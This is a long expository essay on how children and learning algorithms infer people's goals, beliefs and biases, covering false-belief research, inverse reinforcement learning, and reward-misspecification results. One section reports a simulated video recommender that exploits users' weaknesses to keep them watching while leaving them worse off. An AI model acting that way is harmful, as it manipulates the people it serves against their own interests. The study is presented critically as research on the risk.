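The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1992 that children are born with the concepts of belief and desire, and with the rule that people do what they think will get them what they want. On his view, a three-year-old already has this theory but takes a shortcut, predicting that Sally will do whatever would actually get her the marble. The shortcut takes less effort and usually gives the right answer.

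The psychologist Alan Leslie proposed a specialised mental mechanism that generates several beliefs Sally might hold, and a separate process that selects one of them. As *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016) explains, this process selects the child's own belief by default, which is a simple form of charity. To choose the false belief, the child needs enough mental control to suppress that default.

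If Fodor and Leslie are right, children never have to learn the basic concepts from other people's attributions. But we still need to explain why the inborn concepts fit real people. The usual answer is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could tell what others were about to do. This explains why the concepts would predict behaviour well, but accurate predictions don't show that the concepts identify people's goals correctly rather than reversing them.

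Children also need to connect the concepts with what they see. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) had toddlers watch a woman taste raw broccoli and crackers, smiling at one and grimacing at the other. She then held out her hand and asked for some. Most 18-month-olds gave her the food she had smiled at, even if it was the broccoli. Most 14-month-olds gave her crackers, which they liked better themselves. A toddler who took smiles for disgust would have chosen wrongly every time, so the older children already knew which expression meant liking, the one bit that the panel of judges lacked. They may have been born knowing it, or they may have learned it by noticing when they smile themselves.

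### What infants expect of other people

Infants might understand actions in terms of goals before they have the concepts of belief and desire. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then removed the barrier. The small circle now either jumped as before or went straight to the larger one. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement many times. Infants who had first watched the circle jump when nothing was in its way showed no such preference. The researchers concluded that one-year-olds can identify a goal and judge whether an action is a sensible way to reach it.

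This does not require the infants to think about the circle's mind. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, proposed that infants relate an action only to the obstacles that are really there and to the state it will bring about. To do this, they need to assume that agents take efficient routes to their goals, which is a normative assumption about the planner that can be written in a sentence. It works well for competent agents who know the facts, but it fails for Sally, because an observer who assumed she was acting efficiently in the world as it is would conclude that she wanted to visit an empty basket.

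In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that children much younger than Fodor's three-year-old could cope with a case like Sally's. They showed 56 infants aged 15 months an actor who hid a toy in one of two boxes. Sometimes the toy moved while she was away. As the University of Illinois News Bureau describes the results, infants looked longer when she reached for the toy where it was than when she reached where she falsely believed it to be. Leslie wrote that the finding, if correct, gave "dramatic new support" to the idea of a specialised mechanism that matures in the second year of life. Ruffman and Perner questioned this in a reply to him, *Do infants really understand false belief?* (2005).

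The infants' behaviour may have simpler explanations. They may have learned only that people look for things where they last saw them, a rule that doesn't involve beliefs. Cecilia Heyes argued in *False Belief in Infancy* that the actor's return disrupted the infants' memory of the toy's last movement. They would then have looked longer at whatever differed from the scene they remembered, without thinking about what the actor knew.

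The findings have also been hard to repeat. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on the looking-time results and could not reproduce them. Their 18-month-olds seemed to have no clear expectation about someone with a false belief, and may have tracked only whether the person knew or did not know. In another well-known experiment, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) had found that two-year-olds look in advance towards where a mistaken person will search. Hernik, Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, repeated it with 160 children in two laboratories, using the original films. They concluded in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) that the method does not reliably get children to predict actions at all, and so cannot show whether they understand false beliefs.

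The largest study so far is by ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between infant laboratories around the world. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They began with the distinction between knowing and not knowing, which is simpler than the one between true and false belief. Zimmer, whose dissertation reprints the full manuscript, describes the task. In a cartoon, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches this or is behind a door. When the bear enters the tunnel, the picture freezes for four seconds while an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer is watching.

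| Share of looking directed at the mouse's exit (model estimates) | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted. The toddlers' difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the data were about 21 times as likely if the difference was real as if there was none. The evidence from the toddlers' first glances was much weaker. Toddlers did understand the chase. In a pilot study, 65 toddlers spent about 71 per cent of the time watching the correct exit when the bear had seen everything. Perhaps toddlers cannot yet tell a knowing bear from an ignorant one, or perhaps the cartoon confused them, since the bear stays away longer in the version where it ends up ignorant. Toddlers also looked back and forth between the bear and the mouse less often than adults did, so some may not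 have noticed what the bear could see.

Other methods still produce positive results. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers two characters who each opened a box for someone who wanted a toy. If the toy had moved without the characters' knowledge, the toddlers preferred the character who opened the box where it used to be, and so had meant to help. The DFG, Germany's main research funding agency, lists further multi-laboratory studies that should show which methods can be trusted. For now, there is good evidence that toddlers expect people to pursue goals, but much weaker evidence that toddlers understand false beliefs.

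### Revising a theory from evidence

If infants do not understand false beliefs, they have to learn about them later. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that children do this in much the same way that scientists change their theories. A child predicts what people will do, notices when the predictions fail, and eventually replaces the theory.

This seems to lead to the regress, because the child needs a theory of mind to interpret a failed prediction. If Sally goes to the empty basket, she may have a false belief, or she may no longer want the marble. *Intuitive theories of mind* (Goodman et al., 2006) showed how a learner can still make progress by working on several layers at once. The lowest layer contains guesses about what Sally currently wants and believes. The middle layer is a theory of how people form beliefs and act on them. The top layer is the set of theories the learner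 can consider, with a prior probability for each.

Their learner considers two theories, and in both, beliefs and desires together cause actions. In the *copy theory*, a person's belief always matches the world. In the *perspective theory*, it depends on what the person has seen. The learner favours the copy theory at first because it is simpler.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can change. Suppose that a child thinks the copy theory 20 times as likely as the perspective theory, and that nine times out of ten people look for an object where they believe it is. When a searcher has seen everything, both theories lead to the same prediction, so a thousand such searches leave the odds at 20 to 1. A searcher who missed the move has a 90 per cent chance of going to the old place under the perspective theory, but only a 10 per cent chance under the copy theory. Seeing one such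 searcher go to the old place reduces the odds to 20 to 9, and seeing a second reduces them to 20 to 81, which makes the child 80 per cent confident of the perspective theory. She can test the theory without first deciding what Sally believed, because she revises her view of both together.

Goodman and colleagues also tested children, showing some the normal ending, in which the character looks in the old place, and others a "psychic" ending, in which she goes straight to the new one. After surprising endings, some children switched from predictions that fit the copy theory to predictions that fit the perspective theory, but none switched the other way. The model implies this pattern because the perspective theory can account for more kinds of behaviour, so unexpected behaviour counts less against it.

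The calculation depends on what the child assumes about desires. If she thinks that people have lost interest in their things half of the time, and then open one of the two boxes at random, the chance of seeing someone go to the old place becomes 70 per cent under the perspective theory and 30 per cent under its rival. She then needs four such searches instead of two before she favours the perspective theory. A more serious problem is a stranger theory, in which people want to avoid the things they seem to look for and always believe that these are in the other box from the one where they last saw them. This theory predicts exactly the same searches as the perspective theory, and Goodman's learner can ignore it only because it is not among the theories the learner considers.

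Gopnik accepts that children need a starting theory. With Andrew Meltzoff, she later defended what they call *starting-state nativism*, the view that infants are born with a theory but can revise any part of it. But experience can correct only the parts that affect predictions. Theory revision can therefore explain how children learn that people can hold false beliefs, but not why children are right to think that people want the things they pursue rather than want to avoid them.

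### Using oneself as the model

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks people often need no theory because they can use their own minds. To predict what Sally will do, a child imagines having Sally's information and desires, decides what she would do herself, and expects Sally to do the same. To infer a goal from an action, she tries out different goals until one produces that action. In the small world from the earlier sections, with its 256 possible planners, an observer who assumes that others share her planner doesn't have to learn any of the 8 bits needed to specify it. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* suggests that people may use both strategies, and that which works better depends partly on the situation.

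A simulator still has to know her own wants and beliefs. If she could learn them only by watching her own behaviour, she would face the original problem again, this time about herself. Goldman replies that people detect many of their own mental states directly. Gopnik and Astington (1988) found evidence against this. They showed children that a sweet box contained pencils, then asked the children what they had thought was inside before it was opened. Many three-year-olds said pencils, and they made the same mistake about what another child would think. A defender of simulation can answer that forgetting an old belief is different from failing to notice a present one. Zimmer also cites evidence that children use words for knowing and believing about themselves before they use them about others.

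The simulator must also assume that other people resemble her. In his "like me" account, Meltzoff argues that infants recognise this resemblance very early, because they can match movements they see with movements they feel themselves make. He based this partly on reports that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants repeatedly in their first nine weeks and found no reliable imitation, so infants may need time to learn this matching.

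Later in infancy, children clearly draw on their own experience to understand what others can see. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) found that one-year-olds will turn to look where a blindfolded adult is facing, as if she could see through the cloth. Infants who had worn the blindfold themselves mostly stopped doing this. Eighteen-month-olds who had worn a trick blindfold, which looked opaque but was easy to see through, did treat a blindfolded adult as able to see. They could not have learned this by watching other people, since the two blindfolds looked alike from outside. But relying on their own experience would have misled them if the adult had been wearing an ordinary blindfold.

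Simulation probably isn't the only method children use. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* describes two kinds of explanation for how infants predict goals, one based on their own experience of moving and one based on visible cues, such as whether something moves by itself. *The development of children's and adults' use of kinematic cues* reports an experiment in which 98 people watched a hand reach for a near or a far object. Adults used the details of the movement to look ahead to the right object, but children between three and ten did not. If children predicted reaching by simulating it with their own motor system, they should have been able to do this much earlier.

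### Learning from other people's explanations

Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued in 2014 that people learn to read minds much as they learn to read print. Infants have some simpler abilities, but adults teach them the explicit kind, including words for thinking, wanting and pretending. Twin studies give some support to this. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* reports that a large study of five-year-olds attributed differences in theory of mind more to environment than to genes, though a smaller study of three-year-olds had found some genetic influence. Children whose parents often talk about mental states also develop theory of mind earlier.

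The regress is most obvious here, because the lessons, such as "She thinks it's in the basket", are themselves attributions. Heyes and Frith would answer that a beginner at reading needs a patient teacher and attention to the right things, not a theory of writing. *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) lists inborn tendencies that could direct a child's attention, including preferences for faces, speech, hands, eyes and the way living things move. Newborns, and even fetuses in the last third of pregnancy, prefer faces to similarly arranged objects.

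Parents can also name a child's feelings while the child is having them. If a mother says "you're cross" when her daughter is cross, the daughter can attach the word to the feeling without first interpreting her mother's mind. This works only if the mother guesses correctly, which she usually can because she has been cross herself.

The best evidence about how much teaching adds comes from a group of deaf people in Nicaragua, who created a new sign language after a special school brought them together around 1980. Children who joined later developed it further. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. Their test, as described in Scientific American, used a series of pictures in which a boy stores a toy under a bed and leaves, and another boy moves it. The signer completed the story by choosing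 a picture of the first boy looking in the old place or the new one. The adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and did not show that they understood false belief. Over the two years, those whose language developed also improved on the test. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language drives the development of a mature theory of mind, beyond the effect of social experience.

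Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, went further by testing people who had no shared language. Nicaraguan *homesigners* are deaf people who have learned neither a spoken nor a sign language and communicate with their hearing families through gestures of their own. Gagne and Coppola compared four homesigners, aged 26 to 35, with six early signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language and up to eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little schooling.

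The homesigners did as well as both comparison groups at saying what another person could see, working out how an object looked from the other side, and remembering a photograph that no longer matched the scene. They did not succeed at false-belief tasks, even though the researchers kept the language in these tasks to a minimum. Both comparison groups did better, though not everyone in them passed. Lack of schooling cannot easily explain the difference, because the Spanish speakers had attended school for less than half a year on average.

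These four homesigners are the closest human parallel to an algorithm that watches people without understanding what they say about one another. After some thirty years of observing people, they still did not pass the false-belief tests. But the sample is tiny, and the homesigners have ordinary friendships and show no signs of social impairment, so they clearly understand a great deal about other people. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* warns against treating these tasks as a measure of the whole ability. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, reconsiders what they show about deaf people who learned a language late.

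Research on other deaf children has mostly had similar results. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that children with late access to language are also late to understand false beliefs, even on tests that need few words. In *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) scanned 33 children and 36 adults who were fluent in American Sign Language. In children who were first exposed to the language late, the brain's response was less specific to mental states. But a study discussed in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* found that deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on more advanced tests, and that neither their signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their scores. The review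 notes that the tests were probably written, which may have put deaf participants at a disadvantage.

Hearing children begin to learn words for mental states early. Zimmer and colleagues (2025) showed toddlers two characters, one who "knows" that an object is in one box and one who "thinks" it is in the other. Toddlers at 27 months (199 children) and 36 months (131 children) looked more at the box chosen by the character who knew. After the narrator asked where the object was, their preference switched, and it is not clear why. Even so, they responded differently to the two words well before the age when most children pass the Sally test.

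### Learners unlike the people they observe

Psychologists treat these accounts as rivals, but in all of them the child benefits from resembling the people she is trying to understand. She inherits her concepts and first theories from the same ancestors, her own mind is a fair model of theirs, and her teachers can guess what she feels. These assumptions only have to be correct, which the resemblance makes likely. She doesn't need to justify them or even know that she makes them. Children show that a learner with the right starting assumptions can acquire the rest from ordinary life, even if nobody has written those assumptions down. This is consistent with the theorem, because the learner still needs the starting assumptions.

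It is harder to tell how large the assumptions are, partly because most of these experiments test only half of the problem. The experimenter controls what Sally sees and makes it obvious that she wants her marble, so there is a right answer about where she will look. Children who pass have worked out Sally's belief from a known desire. In the draughts game, an observer has to work out the father's desire and his possible mistake together.

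Differences between people suggest what happens when the resemblance is weaker. Zimmer's review finds that autistic adults often do as well as others when researchers ask them directly about people's thoughts, yet have serious difficulties in everyday social life. Some researchers suggest that they reach the right answers through conscious strategies that are too slow or inflexible for conversation. Others point to a mismatch between autistic people's behaviour and what the people around them expect, which would make the difficulty mutual. The evidence is too mixed to decide between these explanations, and Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) doubt that autistic people have any general deficit in theory of mind.

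An algorithm could differ from people much more than people differ from each other. Programmers can build in the assumption that agents act efficiently, or a bias towards faces and voices, and they can train the algorithm to predict what agents will do. They cannot easily teach it as a mother teaches a child when she tells him that he is cross, because nobody knows when to say this to an algorithm. The algorithm could also misjudge people if it used itself as a model of them. For example, a draughts program that never overlooks a jump would infer that the father lost every piece on purpose.

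## Learning people's goals and biases together from examples

A draughts program that can learn from examples how people plan does not have to judge the father by its own standard of play. Researchers have built systems that learn this way, and two, from 2018 and 2019, influenced much of the later work. Both depend on something their designers supplied, though it enters at different points.

### Learning the planner in a gridworld

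*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If we assume the student is noisily rational, we can't tell whether they underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming a specific bias can also go badly wrong. A program that attributes the delay to a weakness for immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

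Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the bias from data instead. They simulated people walking around random 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A person could step in four directions or stay still, and sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated person planned perfectly and five had a bias:

- The myopic person planned only a few steps ahead and never noticed distant rewards.
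- The overconfident person underestimated the risk of slipping and walked close to penalties.
- The underconfident person overestimated that risk and made long detours.
- The naive procrastinator set off for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way.
- The sophisticated procrastinator foresaw this temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it.

A noisy version of each of the six brought the total to twelve.

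The program represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the rewards are known, training can adjust the network until its policies match the person's. Once the network is fixed, the same technique can adjust the rewards until the policies match.

Shah and colleagues derived two algorithms from this and gave each one 8,000 of a person's policies to learn from. They gave the first algorithm the true rewards for 7,000 of these. It learned the planner from them and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. They gave the second algorithm none of the true rewards. They first trained its network to imitate a perfect planner, then let it adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

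Both algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way on every grid. An observer needed a similar assumption to compare the father's games against his brother with those against his daughter. This assumption still allows a reversed account, like the anti-greedy one of the father. The first algorithm rules out the reversal by using known rewards, and the second by using a rational starting point.

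Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by having a perfect planner act on it and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward the planner collected. For comparison, they also inferred rewards with networks that assumed perfect or noisy rationality. The table averages their results over the six people without noise and the six with noise.

| What the program used | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
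|---|---|---|---|
| Network assuming perfect rationality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network assuming noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network started from perfect rationality, then adjusted | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network with neither known rewards nor a rational start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner assuming perfect rationality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

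Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. However, the version of the program without known rewards or a rational start recovered almost nothing about what people wanted, even though it was the best at predicting what they would do. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, this version predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62 and 64 per cent for the two full algorithms.

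Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. They thought the benefit of learning the bias was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network in place of an exact planner. The exact planner scored 96 per cent on the six simulated people without noise, five of whom were biased, but 48 per cent on the noisy ones, where the network trained on known rewards scored 92. Since real people make both random and systematic mistakes, "dwarfed" seems too strong. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases, and warned that they had tested no real people, who probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

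Later work removed much of the loss. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of behaviour and reward to infer what someone wants directly from what they do, without modelling the planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method came close to the maximum score for all twelve simulated people.

The method also worked for a simulated robot arm whose demonstrations looked nothing like good performance. In one task the demonstrator was supposed to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but only gestured towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. The network could also learn from demonstrators who consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as each goal led to a different wrong place. If we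 know from the labels that someone always does the reverse of what they want, their behaviour is as informative as a competent person's. The sign-flipped account of the father is therefore no obstacle to a program with enough correct labels, provided that he behaves the same way in new cases as in the labelled examples.

### Predicting agents whose goals are known

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, published a year before Shah and colleagues' paper, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of simulated agents. In one experiment, the agents moved around 11-by-11 grids containing four coloured objects, and each agent had its own preferences among the objects. One part of ToMnet condenses an agent's earlier episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent's character. Another part processes the current episode so far. A third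 part uses both to predict the agent's next move, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit.

ToMnet learns from many agents how a population tends to behave, so it needs only a few episodes to adjust to a new member. Some agents received a large penalty for every step and usually took the nearest object. If an agent went out of its way for the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek it again from any starting point. ToMnet drew a weaker conclusion about an agent that took a green object that happened to be closest, predicting that it would probably take whatever was closest next time.

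Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of the Sally test. An agent that could see only two squares in each direction saw its favourite blue object, but had to visit a star before returning for it. When the agent reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent was much less likely to turn back towards the old place if the swap happened within view, but turned back as before if it happened out of view. ToMnet, which was given the whole grid, still predicted this difference for agents it had not been trained on, though it slightly overestimated the effect of unseen swaps. Its predictions showed the same pattern even when its training had included no swaps.

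ToMnet had learned how an agent's limited view affects its behaviour, but it couldn't output what an agent believed. To add this ability, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and then trained ToMnet to predict the reports. They wrote that this method "will likely not scale in its current form", partly because it needs access to what others believe. They suggested that people's knowledge of their own minds might provide some of the missing data, though it would be biased and noisy.

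Goals pose a similar problem. When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the numbers that ToMnet assigned to each agent, agents with the same favourite object formed clusters. But the researchers knew which object each cluster favoured only because they had set the agents' rewards. ToMnet would have assigned the same numbers to agents who hated the blue object and always failed to avoid it. Nobody has a record of people's rewards to label the clusters with, so a ToMnet trained on draughts players might separate the father's style from the club champion's without showing what either wants.

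Researchers have since reused the design. *ToMCAT* (2025) applies it to agents that must anticipate their teammates. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise intentions, such as picking up an onion, in the cooking game Overcooked. The designers wrote the list of possible intentions, and the game software supplied the correct answers for training. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) presents a related network, ToMnet-N, as a case study of this approach's limits. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) continues the work on learning from agents' movements.

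### Where the labels come from

In all these experiments, the labels are correct because someone wrote the goals into the simulation. With real people, researchers can come closest to this by assigning the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues cite several studies that estimated how skilled or rational people were by having them perform tasks with known rewards. One study of driving relied only on the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable. Few would dispute such labels, but they are correct only if the participants adopted the goal they were given. If an experimenter asked the father to play his best against his daughter, he might agree but still let her win.

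Outside the laboratory, a label such as "he wanted her to win" has to come from the father or from someone who watched him, so it is an attribution like the aunt's. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) therefore count labelled examples as normative assumptions in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. A label ends the regress only if the designers decide to trust it, and the program can't check whether they are right to.

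Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the reward their method infers approaches the average of the true rewards that go with the observed behaviour. If the labels aren't the true rewards, it will approach the average of the labels instead. Suppose that the father leaves a piece hanging in 1,000 home games, on purpose in 700 of them, but that his kind relatives label 900 as deliberate. A program trained on their labels will learn to estimate a chance of about 90 per cent that he did it on purpose, and more labels of the same kind will make that estimate more precise without moving it towards the true 70 per cent. To correct it, someone would need better labels or a model of how his relatives misjudge him, which would be a theory of mind for the relatives.

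Designers can reduce this risk by collecting labels where people's goals are hardly in doubt, such as in a club final with a cash prize. A program could learn from those games which jumps the father tends to overlook, and use this to interpret his play at home. This assumes that he overlooks the same jumps in both places. The labels from the final are trustworthy because it is so unlike a Sunday game with his daughter, but that difference also makes it less certain that they apply at home.

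This approach can also require many labels. In Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments, each label gave the correct reward for one situation. When the demonstrator circled around the wrong position, the robot arm needed 8,000 labels to close half the distance to the goal in a simple reaching task, but with the same number it closed only 2 per cent in a pick-and-place task. With 12.8 million labels, it closed 93 and 78 per cent. If the labels did not cover some region that the robot could reach, the network sometimes mistakenly inferred high rewards there, which a robot could then pursue. These experiments used no built-in knowledge of planning, so we can't infer from them how many labels a program with such knowledge would need. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to replace known rewards with estimates from sparse annotations, people's choices or their facial expressions. Labels might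 also come from what people have written about one another.

### How errors in the planner affect the inferred goals

A program that learns from a limited number of examples will learn a planner that is only approximately right. Researchers disagree about whether the program's account of people's goals will then also be approximately right.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a pessimistic answer. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the two functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and close to 0.5 for almost any two reward functions. They then ask how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one if the observer sees a person's whole policy but assumes a slightly wrong planner.

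Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), showed that some errors do no harm. An observer who is right about everything except the rationality parameter β will still rank all policies correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the rewards. In the draughts example, β mattered because the onlooker had to weigh a single move against prior odds. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can also make many other mistakes without harm, provided that the person chooses the best action more often than any other. The father does not meet this condition, because his blind spot makes him fall for the same jump in game after game.

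Errors about patience can be much worse. Planners usually discount future rewards, multiplying them by a number γ slightly below one for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ, however small, can lead to an inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The same holds for errors about what the person expects their actions to do.

They explain the result with a world of three states, in which someone can go straight to the end or make a stop on the way. In a version with invented numbers, the father can spend an evening studying openings before a match. Studying costs him 955 units of reward now and brings him 1,000 at the next step, while skipping it is worth 0. He discounts with γ = 0.95, so studying is worth

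0.95 × 1,000 − 955 = −5

and he skips it. An observer who assumes γ = 0.96 would calculate from the true rewards that studying is worth

0.96 × 1,000 − 955 = +5

and would expect him to study. As he doesn't, the observer rejects the true rewards and may conclude that studying costs him 965. Suppose now that 0.96 is the weight he would give the future on reflection, and that his extra impatience is a mistake. A coach who knew his true rewards would then advise him to study, but the observer will advise him not to. An error of 0.01 has reversed the advice.

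The example depends on two large numbers that nearly cancel. If the penalty for studying were only 500 units, studying would be worth 450 or 460, and the observer would make no serious mistake. The theorems concern the worst case among all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, but only if the true one is not among those ruled out.

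Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, at least when actions vary continuously. But their construction places the person's bias at exactly the actions in the data, which they think is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove that

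average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D measures how much the person's actual policy differs from the assumed one in the situations the person meets, and c depends on how sharply the policies respond to the reward. Halving D therefore halves the largest possible error. The condition roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward increases, it never becomes attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation tasks violate this condition.

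Hong and colleagues also tested real people, asking ten volunteers to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program then had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate them. The researchers first gave the program a model of a nearly perfect pilot, then gradually replaced it with a model of the actual players. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the real players.

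The only unknown in this game was one number, the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues assume throughout that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most realistic cases. They also point out that two reward functions can be numerically close but opposite in meaning, as when one gives 0.001 for a win and the other gives −0.001.

The two sets of results are compatible. If an observer already knows that the player wants to land on the pad, a small error about the player's skill leads to a small error about where the pad is. If the player could want anything at all, the same error may make the inferred goal badly wrong. An observer who assumes little about goals therefore needs a much more accurate planner.

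Recent work mostly corrects the planner for one known kind of mistake. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot infers that a person has overlooked some feature of a task and asks for more demonstrations that draw attention to it. The robot then assumes that the person's goals are the same in both sets of demonstrations, but that β for that feature is low in the original set and has a separate value in the new one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who fails to notice a security flaw in some code. An observer can sometimes recover the evaluator's real goals from this mistaken feedback, but only if the observer knows what the evaluator believed.

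*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that agents trained without regard to human biases perform poorly with people, especially on cooperative tasks. Horter and colleagues cite a finding by Chan and colleagues that an observer who knows exactly how a person is irrational can learn more about that person's goals than about a perfectly rational person's. In each case, however, somebody has to tell the observer what kind of mistake to look for, or how to recognise it.

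### Learning weaknesses before goals

A program that has learned the mistakes people make can also exploit those people. The order of learning therefore matters, and Shah and colleagues' first algorithm learns a person's planner before the person's remaining goals. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender to compare the dangers of knowing people's irrationalities with those of knowing their preferences.

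Each day, the recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and it scores a point if the user watches to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe features that a user may value in a video, such as genre and storyline. Five more describe tricks that may keep a user watching, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers for their tastes and weaknesses. If Δ_R is the distance between the user and the video on the first five numbers, and Δ_p the distance on the other five, the probability that the user watches to the end is

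exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

The benefit to the user is 10 − 100Δ_R², where 0 is the value of whatever else the user would have done with the time. A video that matches the user's weaknesses keeps them watching as effectively as one that matches their tastes, but only a match with their tastes makes the video worth watching.

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.70, while another has 0.15 and 0.10. The user has a 47 per cent chance of finishing the first and would gain 5 units from it. They have a 78 per cent chance of finishing the second and would lose 5 units. The recommender will choose the second.

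Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 users. Users finished 77 per cent of the videos from a recommender that had information on both their tastes and their weaknesses, but ended up worse off by about 2.4 units. When a recommender always chose the video best suited to their tastes, they finished only about 46 per cent but were better off by about 3 units. A third recommender started with no information, and its completion rate rose from below 40 per cent as it gathered data on which videos users finished.

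Recommenders that started with information about only users' tastes or only their weaknesses were equally good at keeping people watching, but they affected users differently. The one that started with tastes did the least harm at first and became more harmful as it learned the users' weaknesses. The one that started with weaknesses exploited them as far as it could from the start, and became less harmful as it learned what the users liked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and then deducing their values from behaviour.

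The simulation supports this for a system designed to keep people watching. It doesn't show that knowledge of weaknesses is harmful in itself, since a recommender designed to benefit users could use the same knowledge to avoid videos that merely hook them. Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features were tastes and which were tricks. The recommender could not have learned this distinction from viewing records, because both affect the probability of watching in exactly the same way.

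A recommender meant to help its user has to distinguish the user's goals from their biases, but one designed only to get its videos watched does not. Similarly, an opponent who knows which jumps the father overlooks can beat him without knowing whether he wants to win, while his coach needs to know both. Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to find the necessary normative assumptions by trial and error, so a program could exploit people for some time before it can help them.

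## Looking inside the brain or the program

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. Two programs can produce the same behaviour in different ways, so an observer who examines how they work may find a difference that their behaviour doesn't reveal. Armstrong relied on this in his exchange with the critic of his post about Alice. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* notes that direct access to someone's inner models breaks the rule that agents with the same output must have the same preferences. But an observer with this access still needs to be able to recognise a preference.

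### Programs for Alice

In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong writes a short program for Alice, the poker player who may want Bob's money or may want Bob. The program combines two estimates into a number called P_win:

P_win = a × h₁(her cards, the board) + (1 − a) × h₂(Bob's behaviour)

Here h₁ is the chance that Alice's cards beat a random hand, and h₂ is a guess at her chance of winning based on Bob's behaviour. h₂ falls when Bob looks confident. The setting a, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight each gets. Alice calls Bob's bet if P_win is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. In a variant of the program, she calls if P_win is below 0.5.

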